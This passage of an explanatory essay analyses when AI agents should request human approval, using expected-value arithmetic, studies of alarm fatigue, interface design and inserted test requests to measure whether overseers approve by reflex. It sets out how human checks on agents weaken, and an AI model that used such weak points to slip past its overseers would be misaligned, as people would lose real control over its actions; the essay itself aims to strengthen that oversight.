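Predictions of when people will step in do belong in the calculation, but as part of the value of continuing. Suppose that in case A the programmer is already watching and would take over without a request with probability w. Leaving the agent alone is then worth 0.75w − 0.64(1 − w). If she always responds to a request, asking is worth 0.75, so the gain from asking is

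1.39 × (1 − w).

This is 0.14 when w is 0.9 and 1.25 when w is 0.1. The request is most valuable when she would not have stepped in, but a model that imitates her makes no request in those cases.

An imitating model can still save her the effort of watching. The researchers built one into a browser agent called PlowPilot, which asked for help only when it expected the user to intervene. Sixteen people rated the agent an average of 36.8% higher than earlier participants had rated a version without the model. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier version. The ratings, which covered things like effort, control and perceived speed, show that people liked the requests better, but not whether the requests came in time to prevent mistakes.

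Developers can learn from what people do during a takeover without copying when they do it. Teegavarapu and colleagues give their robot a small extra reward for the actions people take while in control. They estimate the task's ordinary reward separately so that this bonus doesn't spread to earlier states. If it did, the robot could learn to value the mistakes that made the person step in. In their experiments, the method's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the alternatives, with about 30% less human effort. But an overseer who has to choose when to ask still needs labels from measured outcomes, as in branching.

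### Ask less often, or show people more

One response to these limits is to make fewer requests. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore an automated system's advice. This gets worse when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of sound cases. If 1 case in 100 is a failure, 11 of every 12 alarms are false, so someone who starts to ignore them is right most of the time.

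A request can therefore reduce the value of other requests. Suppose an overseer sends a programmer ten important requests a day, each worth 1 if she examines it properly, and she does so 80% of the time. After subtracting 0.05 for each interruption, the ten requests are worth 7.5 a day. The overseer then adds twenty minor requests, each worth 0.2 if she examines it properly, and she now examines only 50% of all thirty properly. The total drops to 5.5. Yet each minor request still seems worth sending on its own, since 0.5 × 0.2 is more than 0.05. Valuing her time by the minute doesn't capture this loss, because she may have plenty of minutes left and still have stopped reading carefully.

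The other response is to improve what she sees. Sheridan and Nadler review 37 accidents and attribute almost all of them to poor design of the system around the operator rather than to random human or machine failure. In one, the automatic speed control of an Airbus A300 disengaged near Florida, and the crew didn't notice that a green indicator had turned amber and a button light had gone out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had set, and stalled. Other aircraft used flashing displays or sounds that continued until the pilot acted.

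Design can change error rates in less dramatic settings too. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared ways of presenting a computer's marks to people searching for cancers. They missed 21% of cancers with one presentation and 32% with another, and the better one didn't cause more false alarms. (The comparison was between two separate experiments, so differences between the participants may have contributed.)

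More information doesn't always help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose manoeuvres with advice from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time when the aid was more transparent and 51.3% when it was less transparent. The difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that transparency alone helps people catch errors. Zhou and colleagues' scheduled checks, by contrast, gave users less to review at once.

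An overseer can also change what happens when the person does nothing. In case A, suppose that half of the 60% of requests that don't lead to a takeover are ones the programmer never sees. If the agent stops unless she tells it to continue, the request is worth

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.64) − 0.05 = 0.078,

instead of −0.114. It now beats quitting, without any improvement in her attention. The new default doesn't help with the requests she approves by reflex, and those are the ones that frequent prompting makes more common.

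For routine commands, the low refusal rate in Anthropic's test is a reason to ask less often, because even a clearer prompt would still be one of dozens. For rare, consequential actions such as payments, removing the request would remove the only check, so it is better to improve the display and the default. A company can measure whether either change works by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful person would refuse, as Anthropic did. With a hundred tests, the standard error of n is about five percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish the 40% in case A from the 48% at which asking becomes worthwhile.
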